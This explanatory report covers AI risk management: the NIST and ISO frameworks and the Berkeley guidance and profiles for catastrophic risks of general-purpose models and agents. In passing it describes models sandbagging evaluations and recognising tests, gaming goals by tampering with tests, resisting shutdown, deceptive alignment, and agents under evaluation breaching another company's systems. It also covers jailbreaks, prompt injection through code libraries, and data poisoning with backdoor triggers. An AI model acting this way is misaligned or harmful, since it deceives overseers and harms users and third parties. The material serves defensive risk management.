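# Turning risk management into technical safeguards for high-consequence AI risks

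## What risk management asks of an organisation, and why severe AI risks strain it

Risk management is the work an organisation does to find out what could go wrong, judge how much it matters and act before it happens. Hospitals, airlines and chemical plants all practise it, and governments and researchers now ask developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to do the same. They are partly concerned with high-consequence risks, which are possible events that would cause severe or catastrophic harm to society, even if those events are unlikely. Examples include help with building a biological weapon and a large cyberattack. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Risk management is an old method with settled steps, but those steps do not specify what an engineer who trains or runs such a model should do.

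### Likelihood and severity

*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard numbered ISO 31000, is the best-known general guide to the subject. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk more narrowly for AI, as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences.

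The simplest way to combine the likelihood and severity of a harm is to multiply them. If a back injury in a warehouse has a one in ten chance of happening in a year and would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £1,000 a year. An event with a one in a million chance of happening in a year and a cost of £1 billion has the same expected loss, but the two risks are very different to manage. The warehouse has about a 65% chance of at least one injury over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so its records will soon show whether the estimate was roughly right. The rarer event has about a 0.001% chance of happening in those ten years. If its true probability were a hundred times higher, the expected loss would be £100,000 a year, but the records would almost certainly look the same.

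ISO's definition of likelihood covers subjective judgements and verbal descriptions as well as measured frequencies. An organisation can therefore record a likelihood for a rare event, but meeting the definition does not make the estimate accurate.

### The cycle in a warehouse

ISO divides the risk management process into setting the context, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them, treating them, and monitoring the result, with consultation and record-keeping throughout. In *Example risk assessment for a warehouse*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the manager of a site with 12 staff assesses the risks largely by walking around and asking questions.

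The context here is the site, the people who work in it and the level of risk the manager is prepared to accept. To identify hazards, the manager tours the building, talks to supervisors and the union's safety representative, and reads the accident book for past problems. Analysis means working out who could be harmed, how, how badly and how likely that is. An HSE example from 2006 has an entry for lifting cartons and rolls of stretch-wrap, which could give any of the warehouse staff back pain.

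Evaluation compares that finding with what the organisation will accept. In the 2006 example, a conveyor and lift trucks already did most of the lifting, but workers still did some tasks by hand, so the assessor asked for further action. Another entry, for a place with adequate lighting and permanent steps with a handrail, ends with "no further action required". Treatment of the lifting risk meant training all warehouse staff and assessing the remaining tasks more closely, with initials and dates recorded beside the actions. Someone then has to check whether the treatment worked, so the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, a professional body, describes risk assessments as "live documents" in *Understanding risk assessment*.

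Risk managers call the conveyor, the handrail and the training "controls". In AI the usual word is "safeguard", meaning any technical or organisational measure intended to lower a risk. IOSH lists several kinds of control, including removing the hazard altogether, engineering measures such as machine guards, administrative measures such as training, and protective equipment. In a note to its definition of a control, ISO warns that controls may not have the effect people intend or assume, which is why risk management includes a monitoring step.

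Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place, such as the risk that a trained worker still injures their back. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation or society has decided not to exceed, and the purpose of evaluation is to keep residual risk below it. A risk register, of which the 2006 warehouse table is a small example, lists the risks with their priority, their owners and the plans for dealing with them.

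### What the two frameworks produce on paper

ISO 31000 is a 16-page guidance document that applies to any organisation and any type of risk. ISO states that nobody can be certified for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023 and under revision, adapts the same ideas to AI. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and not specific to any sector. It has four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into dozens of desired outcomes. Most of these outcomes result in a document.

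| Function | What the organisation does | What it has on paper afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policy and assigns responsibility | Risk policies, documented roles, an inventory of AI systems, a timetable for review, a procedure for retiring systems |
| Map | Describes the system and its setting | Intended uses and users, the organisation's risk tolerance, the limits of the system's knowledge, the likelihood and magnitude of each impact |
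| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Test sets and metrics, results on safety, security, privacy and bias, a note of any risks that it cannot or will not measure |
| Manage | Decides what to do, and does it | A decision on whether to proceed, ranked treatment plans, a statement of residual risks, plans for monitoring and incidents |

The Govern function applies across the other three. Most users would start with Map, though NIST says the actions are not a checklist and do not have to be done in order.

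One outcome under Measure shows how far the framework goes and where it stops. Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely. This is a demanding standard. But NIST does not prescribe a tolerance; where no established guideline exists, the organisation should define a reasonable one. A developer can therefore meet the requirement by improving the system or by choosing a more generous tolerance. The choice matters more for AI than for a business that mostly endangers its own assets, since many of the people harmed by an AI system may have no say in how its developer sets the limit. (The research group SaferAI has proposed a way to put numbers on tolerances.)

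NIST says that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. The passage gives no test for when such risks are present. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved.

### A duty and an action

The instruction "manage the risk of misuse" sets a duty without specifying an action. An engineer could respond by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or vetting customers. Management could also accept the risk and record that decision, since accepting a risk is one of NIST's standard responses, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. The organisation could document any of these responses as managing the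 risk.

A second person can check whether an organisation has followed the instruction "Block these requests and test the block monthly", because it specifies a list of requests, a mechanism, a date and a result. The test is monthly because a block that held in January may fail in February if attackers have learned something new. Some of the evidence for this comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with over 100 contributors and an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies. It describes experiments in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training, and an initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

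The concrete instruction covers less than the broad duty. It misses requests that nobody thought to list, and users can sometimes get a harmful answer by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps. A team could pass its test every month while the misuse continued by another route. The broad duty is therefore still useful as a standard for judging whether the list is the right one. The frameworks mostly leave readers to translate the broad duty into concrete instructions.

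### Where severe AI risks strain the cycle

The warehouse manager had an accident book, could see the hazards by walking round the building, and had only one site to consider. The harm could also happen only once people were working there. Each of these advantages is weaker when managing high-consequence AI risks.

Severe AI risks have little accident history. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk, where likelihood and severity can be estimated, from uncertainty, where at least one of them cannot be estimated reliably. It puts many emerging AI risks in the second category. For instance, it may be clear that AI systems can help with certain hacking tasks but unclear how much they will raise the frequency or severity of attacks across an economy. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability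 targets, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This mostly affects the analysis step, which is supposed to produce the numbers.

Severe AI risks are hard to identify because models learn their abilities from data, and developers cannot always predict which abilities will emerge, so they have to test for dangerous ones afterwards. In experiments, models have sometimes underperformed on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A test that finds no dangerous abilities is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices make biological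 weapons.

A frontier model also has no single context to set, because the same few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere. One fault can therefore spread through all of these applications at once. Using several suppliers gives only partial protection, since separately developed models may share weaknesses. The developer is poorly placed to fill in the Map documents. NIST points out that developers often lack information about how others will use an AI system, while deployers may not recognise risks that their own use creates.

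Finally, harm can begin before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents still under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Much risk management centres on the launch, with testing before it and monitoring after, but safeguards that start at launch come too late for such an event.

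The risk management cycle is still useful despite these problems. A developer can assign owners, keep a register and test its safeguards without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but it cannot show by calculation that the residual risk is below the tolerance. Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers, produced with support from the Montreal research institute Mila, that proposes relying less on prediction and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the capacity to change course.

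A related idea is defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through. But if the same trick defeats all three layers, the figure is closer to one in ten. For new kinds of attack, nobody knows in advance how much the layers' weaknesses overlap.

### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

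ISO 31000 and the NIST framework are soft law, which includes guidance, standards and pledges that organisations may follow but courts do not enforce as such. Hard law is binding and has legal consequences. Both apply to the warehouse, where regulations from 1999 underlie the advice in HSE's *Managing risks and risk assessment at work*. Employers in major-hazard industries need more detailed arrangements than a warehouse does. Hard and soft law can also work together in AI. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with its rules on general-purpose models.

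A policy-oriented approach works through laws, regulators, liability or agreements between organisations rather than through engineering. For example, a statute that requires developers to report serious incidents is a policy measure, while a filter on a model's outputs is a technical one. How binding a text is does not determine how precise it is. A voluntary manual can set out the test, the pass mark and the date, even when the law requires only "appropriate" risk management without specifying what engineers must do.

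Most AI risk management has so far been voluntary. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. A frontier safety framework describes how a company plans to manage the risks of its most capable models. Many rely on if-then commitments, in which the company commits to having specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish such frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges in December 2024.

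These figures show only how many companies have written a framework. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. A few set numerical limits on test scores, which measure what a model can do. Aviation and nuclear power set explicit quantitative limits on the risk itself, but the AI frameworks typically do not. They also do not fully align with international risk management standards. No standardised external audits check whether companies follow their frameworks, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect companies' practices or the risks.

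## The 2022 Berkeley guidance on catastrophic AI risks

While NIST was still drafting its framework, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote guidance on catastrophic risk that they expected the framework to lack. Their paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), offers passages that NIST could insert into the framework and lists topics for later editions. They published it in June 2022 and last revised it in February 2023, a month after the framework came out.

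In a 2021 concept paper, NIST suggested that work on catastrophic risks should consider the combined risk from unlikely but severe events, and the need to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned with human intentions. But NIST mostly described such risks as a challenge for the framework and gave little detail on how to handle them. Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write the detail, so they drafted it themselves.

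They expected NIST's framework to be influential even though it is voluntary. Insurers and courts may treat following its advice as a sign that a developer took due care, and governments sometimes turn voluntary guidance into law.

### Tests for usable guidance

The authors set ten criteria and planned to propose a passage for the first edition only if it appeared to meet all of them. They wanted the guidance to be clear and easy to use, without imposing unreasonable costs. It also had to be checkable, either by a programmer's automated test or by an auditor reading the records. If nobody could measure a risk, an organisation should at least be able to document what it had done about it.

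Each piece of the guidance had to be modular, so that the rest would still be usable if one part failed. The guidance also had to fit into enterprise risk management, the system a business uses to track its major risks, so that a company could add AI entries to the risk register it already kept. Other criteria included compatibility with existing standards and a low chance of misuse over about ten years.

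The authors' example of the right level of detail was a guide to "abuse cases" from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes advice on software security. They recognised that instructions detailed enough for one industry may be unusable in another.

They judged that their four recommendations for the first edition appeared to meet "many key criteria", and named four: the pieces were small, separable, based on citable practice and relevant to NIST's legal mandate. They said only that they had kept the other criteria in mind while drafting, including whether the guidance was actionable and whether anyone could check it. They asked reviewers about both.

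To see what the recommendations involve, suppose a company sells a model that writes and repairs software for businesses. It plans a successor that will take a hundred times as much computing power to train.

### Listing unintended uses and misuse

The company first lists beneficial uses other than the one it intends, such as teaching programming, by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at what competitors' customers do. It also makes a separate list of misuse cases, which the authors define as ways that an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse the system, deliberately or by accident.

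Staff from product development, operations, user experience, policy and ethics work on both lists. Security specialists join them for the misuse cases, and marketing and sales staff for the beneficial uses. The guidance also suggests considering whether to include researchers, who know more about what the system can do, and people from outside the company.

The team can use existing threat catalogues as a starting point for identifying misuse. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS for attacks on AI systems and ATT&CK for cyberattacks in general. Microsoft has published a list of ways machine learning fails. NIST's guide to assessing information security risks, SP 800-30, has an appendix of threat events that includes accidents as well as attacks.

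For each misuse case, the team records whether an attacker could target the model or use it to attack someone else. A criminal who asks the coding model for ransomware is using it against others, while one who hides instructions in a public code library, so that the model copies out passwords when it reads the file, is attacking the model. These cases need different safeguards. Refusing harmful requests may stop the ransomware, but in the second case the customer's request is innocent. The team should also list the case of a hurried programmer who accepts a suggested command and accidentally wipes a customer database.

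The company should list potential uses no later than the planning and design stage. It should look for misuse cases at every major stage, from planning and data collection to the system's retirement. It should review both lists by the next important milestone or within a year, whichever comes first. It should also give staff and outsiders a way to report misuse that the team did not foresee, and protect those who report it.

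The company then adds the misuse cases to its risk register and security testing plans. If customers might plausibly use the model for something more sensitive than the company intended, such as controlling medical equipment, it should consider assessing that use too. Management can then forbid some uses. The guidance cites the precedent of OpenAI, which listed possible misuses of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. That list apparently influenced which uses of GPT-3 OpenAI later prohibited.

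This is one of the more usable parts of the guidance, because an auditor can check who attended, which catalogues they consulted and when they last updated the list. An auditor would find it harder to tell whether the list is complete. For large models, the guidance therefore recommends looking for risks again after training, when the team can examine what the model has learned.

### Widening the assessment to catastrophe

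A company's usual risk assessment may focus on common events and harm to the company itself. Barrett and colleagues ask for a wider scope that includes harm to individuals, groups, other organisations and society. Harm to society includes damage to critical infrastructure, the economy, national security, democratic institutions and the environment. They add that the wider scope is also in a company's own interest, because a company that causes a disaster for society could ruin its reputation or face lawsuits.

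The assessors should consider more than the most likely scenarios, and should not drop a scenario because they cannot yet estimate its probability or severity. For powerful systems, they should also ask whether their answers would change if they looked beyond the next year. They should write down in advance which events would require a new assessment, such as a safeguard failing or much more powerful AI arriving earlier than expected.

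The guidance uses a five-level scale, adapted from SP 800-30, to rate the severity of effects on the organisation, individuals, other organisations or society as a whole.

| Impact level | Expected effect | What this could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | More than one of the outcomes in the next row |
| High | A severe or catastrophic effect | The organisation cannot perform a primary function; major financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
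| Moderate | A serious effect | Primary functions continue but are much less effective; significant financial loss; significant injuries that do not threaten life |
| Low | A limited effect | Primary functions are noticeably less effective; minor financial loss; minor harm to people |
| Very low | A negligible effect | Almost no damage |

The 2022 Berkeley guidance keeps most of NIST's wording but expands the "high" level with a set of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

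One factor is that systems relying on the same model could fail together. If a coding model keeps making the same security mistake, the same attack could work on hospitals, banks and power companies that use its code.

Another is the potential for harms that build up across society. Small harms can accumulate, and an event that is unlikely in any one year can become likely over a longer period. For example, an event with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). Some harms appear only when many people use a system, so tests of a single copy would miss them. Others appear only when the system becomes more capable or when something else goes wrong at the same time. The guidance gives particular attention to bias that affects a large part of the population in the same way.

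They also include the potential for many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the developer's intended use. This applies to general-purpose models and to systems that could help improve the most advanced AI. A coding model might be both. The authors quote a warning from DeepMind's 2022 AlphaCode paper that coding ability could lead to systems that "recursively write and improve themselves".

The last factor is a mis-specified goal, in which a system pursues a measurable target that differs from what its designers want. A social media algorithm optimized to hold people's attention may learn to show them extremist content. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with the tests.

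These additions make it harder to overlook a risk to society, but the scale is too coarse to rank catastrophes. "High" covers an accident that kills one person as well as one that kills a million, and "very high" requires only several severe effects. The added factors also describe causes of harm, while the rest of the scale describes its size. Having many possible uses, for example, distinguishes general-purpose models from narrow ones but doesn't show which general-purpose model is the most dangerous. The guidance partly addresses these problems by suggesting that assessments of general-purpose models also estimate the number of deaths or the years of healthy life lost. Even rough estimates can show that one scenario is thousands of times worse than another.

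### Human rights and reporting

The human rights recommendation turns articles of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions about an AI system. How could biased data affect equal protection? Could someone use the system for surveillance? How might it affect freedom of expression, peaceful assembly or democratic participation? Could it displace workers and lower their standard of living? The coding company would have to take the last question seriously, because its product does work that people are paid to do.

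The procedure comes from the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles for business. The company should assess an AI system's effects on human rights as early as possible and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. It should act on any harm it finds, track whether the response worked, and give people who were harmed a way to complain and obtain a remedy. If the harm could be severe, the company should also tell people about the risk and how it is responding.

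Barrett and colleagues justify these checks by arguing that harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe if they are widespread or correlated, and that catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people. Developers can also draw on human rights law, in which governments have worked out definitions of terms such as privacy and discrimination over decades. However, the questions give developers no threshold for unacceptable harm and no guidance on what to do when two rights conflict.

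Under the fourth recommendation, the company reports the risk factors it has found, either before or when it releases the system. It tells customers and others outside the company about risks to people, other organisations and society, but it need not share its analysis of risks to its own reputation or staff morale. It can report a risk even if it can only say that the risk needs more research.

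The guidance recommends that these reports cover misuse without helping attackers. The coding company could warn customers that hidden instructions in a code library might manipulate the model, while withholding the exact wording that worked in its tests. After an incident, it should report what happened and the type and severity of the harm, using the categories in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The guidance sets no deadline for incident reports and recommends them only "as appropriate in context", which leaves a company a lot of discretion.

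### Raising compute in small steps

The most specific engineering advice appears in a different part of the paper. The authors thought that general-purpose AI needed its own profile, a version of the NIST framework adapted to such systems, and that writing one would take more research. Berkeley researchers later wrote such a profile. The 2022 paper offered a set of technical steps to illustrate what one might contain. The authors intended these steps for the few developers of large general-purpose models, so as not to burden makers of small, narrow systems. Most of the steps begin with "consider", so a developer could think about one, decide against it and still say that it had followed the advice.

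One of these steps concerns compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Because a larger model's abilities are hard to predict, Barrett and colleagues suggest increasing compute no more than about threefold at a time and testing the model after each increase. Small increases give testers a better chance of noticing a dangerous ability while it is still weak, when it may be easier to respond.

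The fictional company wants to increase compute a hundredfold. Four increments would multiply it by at most 3⁴ = 81 and five by at most 3⁵ = 243, so the company needs five increments and five rounds of testing, the last on the full-size model. It could use five equal steps of about 2.5 times each.

If every increment involves training a new model from scratch, the schedule that needs the least extra compute works backwards from the final model, dividing compute by three each time. The four intermediate models would use about 33%, 11%, 4% and 1% of the final model's compute, or roughly half in total. The company could avoid most of this by pausing a single training run for tests, but a half-trained large model may behave differently from a fully trained smaller one. The guidance does not specify whether pauses would count.

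The guidance also calls for especially thorough testing if a developer triples compute in one step, or doubles the amount of data or the number of parameters, the internal values a model adjusts as it learns. This second rule gives some protection if a developer takes bigger steps than the guidance recommends. The guidance gives the figure of three as an example and does not derive it, so there is no particular reason to think that a 2.9-fold increase is safe or a 3.1-fold increase is dangerous.

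There is a good argument for testing models at some fixed increment of compute, because such a schedule does not depend on anyone noticing a jump in capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer only 10% for how often it promises to test its models. The developer had committed to testing before a new model's first external deployment and when a model showed meaningful new capabilities. The reviewers objected that by the time anyone notices a jump, it may already be too large for the safeguards.

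However, compute is only a stand-in for capability. A company can improve a model with better training methods or new tools without using much more compute. Anthropic later used a broader trigger for full testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The trigger was either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also accounts for better training methods, or six months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Under the fourfold rule, a hundredfold increase would trigger three rounds of tests, at 4, 16 and 64 times the original compute. The rule does not limit how fast compute can grow.

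The tests have to work whatever the size of the steps. Barrett and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and suggest using other AI models to generate some of the test cases. But they concede that some dangerous abilities may be difficult or impossible to detect in more advanced systems. Newer models can also recognise tests, which makes detection harder.

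The steps also lack criteria for passing. Suppose that after the third increment the coding model starts finding serious security flaws that its predecessor missed. It is valuable for the company to learn this before training the full-size model, but the compute rule does not specify whether the company should then stop, add safeguards or carry on.

### Limiting what a model can reach

Several other steps limit the damage a model could do if it behaved badly. Barrett and colleagues advise against letting a model learn in an open-ended way with live web access. They suggest blocking web forms and HTTP POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. They also treat a system's ability to send out information in these ways as a sign that it is high-risk.

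The Berkeley guidance drew on *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answered questions by searching the web. Its developers pointed out that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer. If it happened to do this during training and earned a better score, training would reinforce the behavior. The developers allowed the model only to send search queries and follow existing links, and they considered the risk very low. They argued that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training.

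Blocking forms would not prevent every way of sending information out, since a search query can also carry information. But ordinary network software can enforce this simple rule without determining the model's goal.

Later practice departed from this advice. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes tests on live websites of a web agent, an AI system that carries out tasks online. Because such agents could take harmful actions, the researchers had a person check every action before the agent carried it out. An agent that cannot submit a form is of little use for booking a flight or applying for a job, so developers had a strong reason to drop the restriction.

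*WebGuard* (2025) instead uses a second model to judge how much each proposed action would change and whether the user could undo it. Logging out of an account or adding an item to a shopping cart counts as low risk. This approach lets an agent do far more than a ban on forms would, but the protection depends on the second model judging correctly each time. A person who checks every action may be more reliable, but could not keep up with thousands of agents.

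The broader principle behind the web restrictions has aged better than the restrictions themselves. "Least privilege" is the cybersecurity rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Barrett and colleagues would apply it to what a model can read, how it can communicate and what actions it can take, forbidding anything the developer has not allowed. The coding model could read one customer's project and run tests on an isolated machine, but it could not open the payroll system or send email. This would limit what it could steal if hidden instructions in a code library took control of it.

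The guidance also suggests giving systems no more capabilities than they need to do their job reliably. This is sensible for a narrow product but hard to reconcile with a general-purpose model, which customers buy because it can do many things.

### Data, shut-off and release

Trusted training data protects against poisoning, in which an attacker plants material that changes what a model learns. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, the coding model might write secure software until it sees a certain project name, and then insert a flaw. The authors suggest using only trusted data instead of unfiltered web material, and checking for backdoors after training. They cite software from TrojAI, a US research programme, as a possible tool.

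The 2022 Berkeley guidance's advice on data went against common practice even at the time. The guidance acknowledges that developers of the largest models often relied heavily on unfiltered web data, and that trusted sources might not supply enough. Testing for backdoors is more practical but less certain, because the testers do not know the trigger.

Before releasing a model, or even before training it, developers can also install a switch that immediately shuts down the machines in a data centre. Industrial robots often have a similar emergency switch. The data-centre switch would be useful if a model began to behave dangerously during training, when limits on customers would have no effect. The guidance notes that an advanced model might find a way around the switch, so developers may also need training methods that keep it from resisting interruption. A switch also works only if someone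 with the authority to use it notices the problem in time.

Barrett and colleagues recommend releasing models with limited access at first, then expanding it gradually while watching for misuse. They cite OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in stages and offered GPT-3 through an online service it controlled, and Meta, which gave full access to OPT-175B only to researchers, for noncommercial use. If the coding company discovers criminals using its service, it can close their accounts or withdraw the model. It would lose these options if it published the model's parameters, because anyone could keep a copy.

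Finally, the guidance suggests that companies decide in advance which risks they will not accept. In its example, a company would refuse to develop or deploy an advanced AI agent if the agent could cause physical harm and there was a substantial chance that it had the wrong goals and that nobody could adequately prevent or detect this. One such case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal.

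According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, this idea became common practice, at least on paper, through the frontier safety frameworks that companies began to publish in September 2023. But the original example leaves room for interpretation with phrases such as "substantial chance", and so do later thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) says OpenAI's thresholds describe qualitatively what a model might help someone do, and notes that OpenAI has not explained how it defined them.

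When one company builds a model and another turns it into a product, the guidance would assign each task to whichever company has substantially more information and ability to do it. The company that built the model would test for dangerous abilities, forbid high-stakes misuse and tell its customers about the risks. A hospital software firm that uses the model would assess the risks in hospitals. If that firm trained the model further, it should also consider applying the relevant technical steps, since the new version may have abilities that the original lacked.

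### Risks that nobody can measure yet

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is much they cannot measure. They think NIST should eventually help developers assess several properties that need more research, including how well a system's goals match those of its designers, how general its abilities are, and how far it could improve itself. They also acknowledge the limits of numerical risk estimates, which often depend on expert judgement when an event is rare or new.

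The guidance's solution is to make the risk management process measurable when the risk itself can't be measured. A company can record that it considered a scenario, put it in the risk register, named the events that would trigger a new assessment and tested its safeguards. This is better than leaving the scenario out, which may happen if a risk register includes only quantified risks. An outsider can also check these records.

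Yet none of these records would show how large the residual risk is. NIST notes in its framework that difficulty in measuring a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. Whether to proceed therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Uncertainty favours release if the company may continue until someone demonstrates a danger, but it favours waiting if the company must first show that the system is safe.

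The *WebGPT* developers leaned towards the second approach for more capable models. NIST's Playbook, a companion to the framework that suggests actions for each outcome, mentions it as an option. Its *Map* section says an organisation may consider a "no-go" decision if identifying a system's risks is prohibitively difficult. Barrett and colleagues recommend unacceptable-risk thresholds but do not give a general rule for when a company cannot tell whether it has crossed one.

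### What NIST adopted

In September 2022, the four authors and Mark Nitzberg, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, sent NIST detailed comments on its second draft. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked for two levels of change. The smaller was for NIST to list the guidance as a reference for two outcomes, one on understanding a system's uses and one on the likelihood and size of its impacts. For the larger, NIST could copy or adapt the guidance's instructions on misuse cases, catastrophic factors and human rights.

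NIST took part of the small step by listing the paper in its Playbook as a reference for the outcome on impacts, but not for the one on uses. The Playbook's suggested actions on impacts include establishing a scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green, and applying it consistently. Those actions do not mention the catastrophic factors, so a developer would have to follow the reference to find them.

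The group had more success defending a sentence already in the draft, which called for stopping development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present. It pointed out to NIST that SP 800-30 already used "catastrophic" in its impact scale. NIST kept the instruction in the final framework with slightly different wording.

The UC Berkeley group also objected to a draft change that would have organisations plan responses only to the "most significant" risks. It argued that organisations should decide what to do about every risk they identify, since some of the smaller ones may be cheap to reduce. The final text refers to risks "deemed high priority", which is close to the wording the group had opposed. An organisation that gives an unfamiliar catastrophic risk a low priority could therefore leave it without a planned response.

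## The Berkeley profiles for general-purpose models and AI agents

Berkeley researchers proposed a profile for general-purpose AI in their 2022 guidance and published the first version in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) is the expanded version 1.1. A foundation model learns from broad data, and other developers can adapt it to many tasks. The profile is mainly for the few companies that build the largest models, including models they use only internally. A second profile, for AI agents, followed in February 2026.

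### How the general-purpose profile works

The profile follows the numbering of the NIST framework, which divides its four functions into numbered outcomes such as "Govern 2.1". Each outcome has a row in a table, where the researchers explain how it applies to general-purpose models and add excerpts from NIST's Playbook and its 2024 profile on generative AI. Some rows, such as the one on keeping an inventory of AI systems, contain only NIST's advice.

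A company that already uses the NIST framework can therefore go through the profile outcome by outcome. But one subject may be spread over several rows. For example, someone who wants advice on shutting down a model has to read both Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4.

Barrett and colleagues mark nine steps as high priority and treat them as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile.

| NIST outcome | High-priority step |
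|---|---|
| Manage 1.1 | Check or update the other steps before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment |
| Govern 2.1 | Take on the risk tasks for which the company has enough information and ability, or substantially more than others in the supply chain |
| Map 1.5 | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Map 1.1 | Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts, including impacts on fundamental rights |
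| Map 5.1 | Identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm |
| Measure 1.1 | Use red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
| Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
| Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Reduce risk throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits, gradual increases in scale and staged release |
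| Govern 4.2 | Report risk factors inside and outside the company |

Most of this comes from the 2022 guidance, including the factors that could lead to catastrophe and the small increases in compute. The main change is that the recommendations are firmer. Most of the technical steps in 2022 were only things to "consider", but a developer now has to take all nine steps to claim it has met the profile's minimum. The profile is still voluntary, and nobody enforces the minimum.

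### Two outcomes in detail

Under NIST's Govern 2.1, roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risks are documented and clear throughout the organisation. A company could meet this with an organisation chart. Barrett and colleagues keep the 2022 guidance's division of labour between companies, and also ask a firm that builds a product on a model to report serious flaws to the model's developer.

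The profiles suggest that developers adopt "three lines of defence", in which separate teams take risks, oversee them and audit the result. The research team reports to the chief executive. The risk management team, which can include security and legal staff, reports to the board or its risk committee, and internal auditors report to the board or its audit committee. If the research team wanted to launch a model and the risk team objected, the risk team could go to the board without the chief executive's permission. An outsider can easily check whether these reporting lines exist. However, the profiles only ask developers to "consider" the arrangement.

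Govern 1.7 is about retiring AI systems safely. NIST's Playbook mostly suggests steps that a business would take when retiring any software, such as keeping records and moving customers to a replacement. The Berkeley researchers add that a developer cannot retire systems that other people have built with its published or stolen parameters.

A developer therefore has to think about shutdown before releasing a model. Under Manage 2.4, a company that plans to publish a model's parameters should first offer the model through a service it controls. It should publish them only if no substantial harm has emerged over a "sufficient time period" and it is confident enough in its risk management. The most capable models should get the longest and most thorough testing. The profile makes the order of steps clear but sets no minimum waiting time, so a company that waited two weeks and one that waited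 two years could both say they had followed it.

### Deciding whether to proceed

Companies should revisit their risk assessments before major investments, especially before they start training a new frontier model. Barrett and colleagues want a developer to learn what its current model can do before taking on the costs and risks of the next one. This timing is sensible because stopping becomes harder once a company has paid for a training run.

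In the profile, the decision depends on the thresholds the company has set under Map 1.5. Those thresholds should rule out a "substantial probability" of catastrophic outcomes that the company has not adequately mitigated. "Substantial probability" leaves as much room for interpretation as a similar phrase in the 2022 guidance.

Red teaming provides some of the evidence for the decision. Developers of large models usually train a model, analyse it, customise it and analyse it again, often several times before release. The later analyses matter because customising a model can add abilities. The researchers recommend red teams independent enough of the development team to give a relatively unbiased view. They also expanded version 1.1's treatment of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because it could mislead even independent testers.

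Companies should also keep tracking important risks that they cannot yet measure, such as weaknesses from poisoned training data or a badly specified goal. One way to learn about these risks is to pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. A company that sells a coding model could keep hidden backdoors on its risk register even after a scan found none, so that managers remember the risk when they decide whether to release the model.

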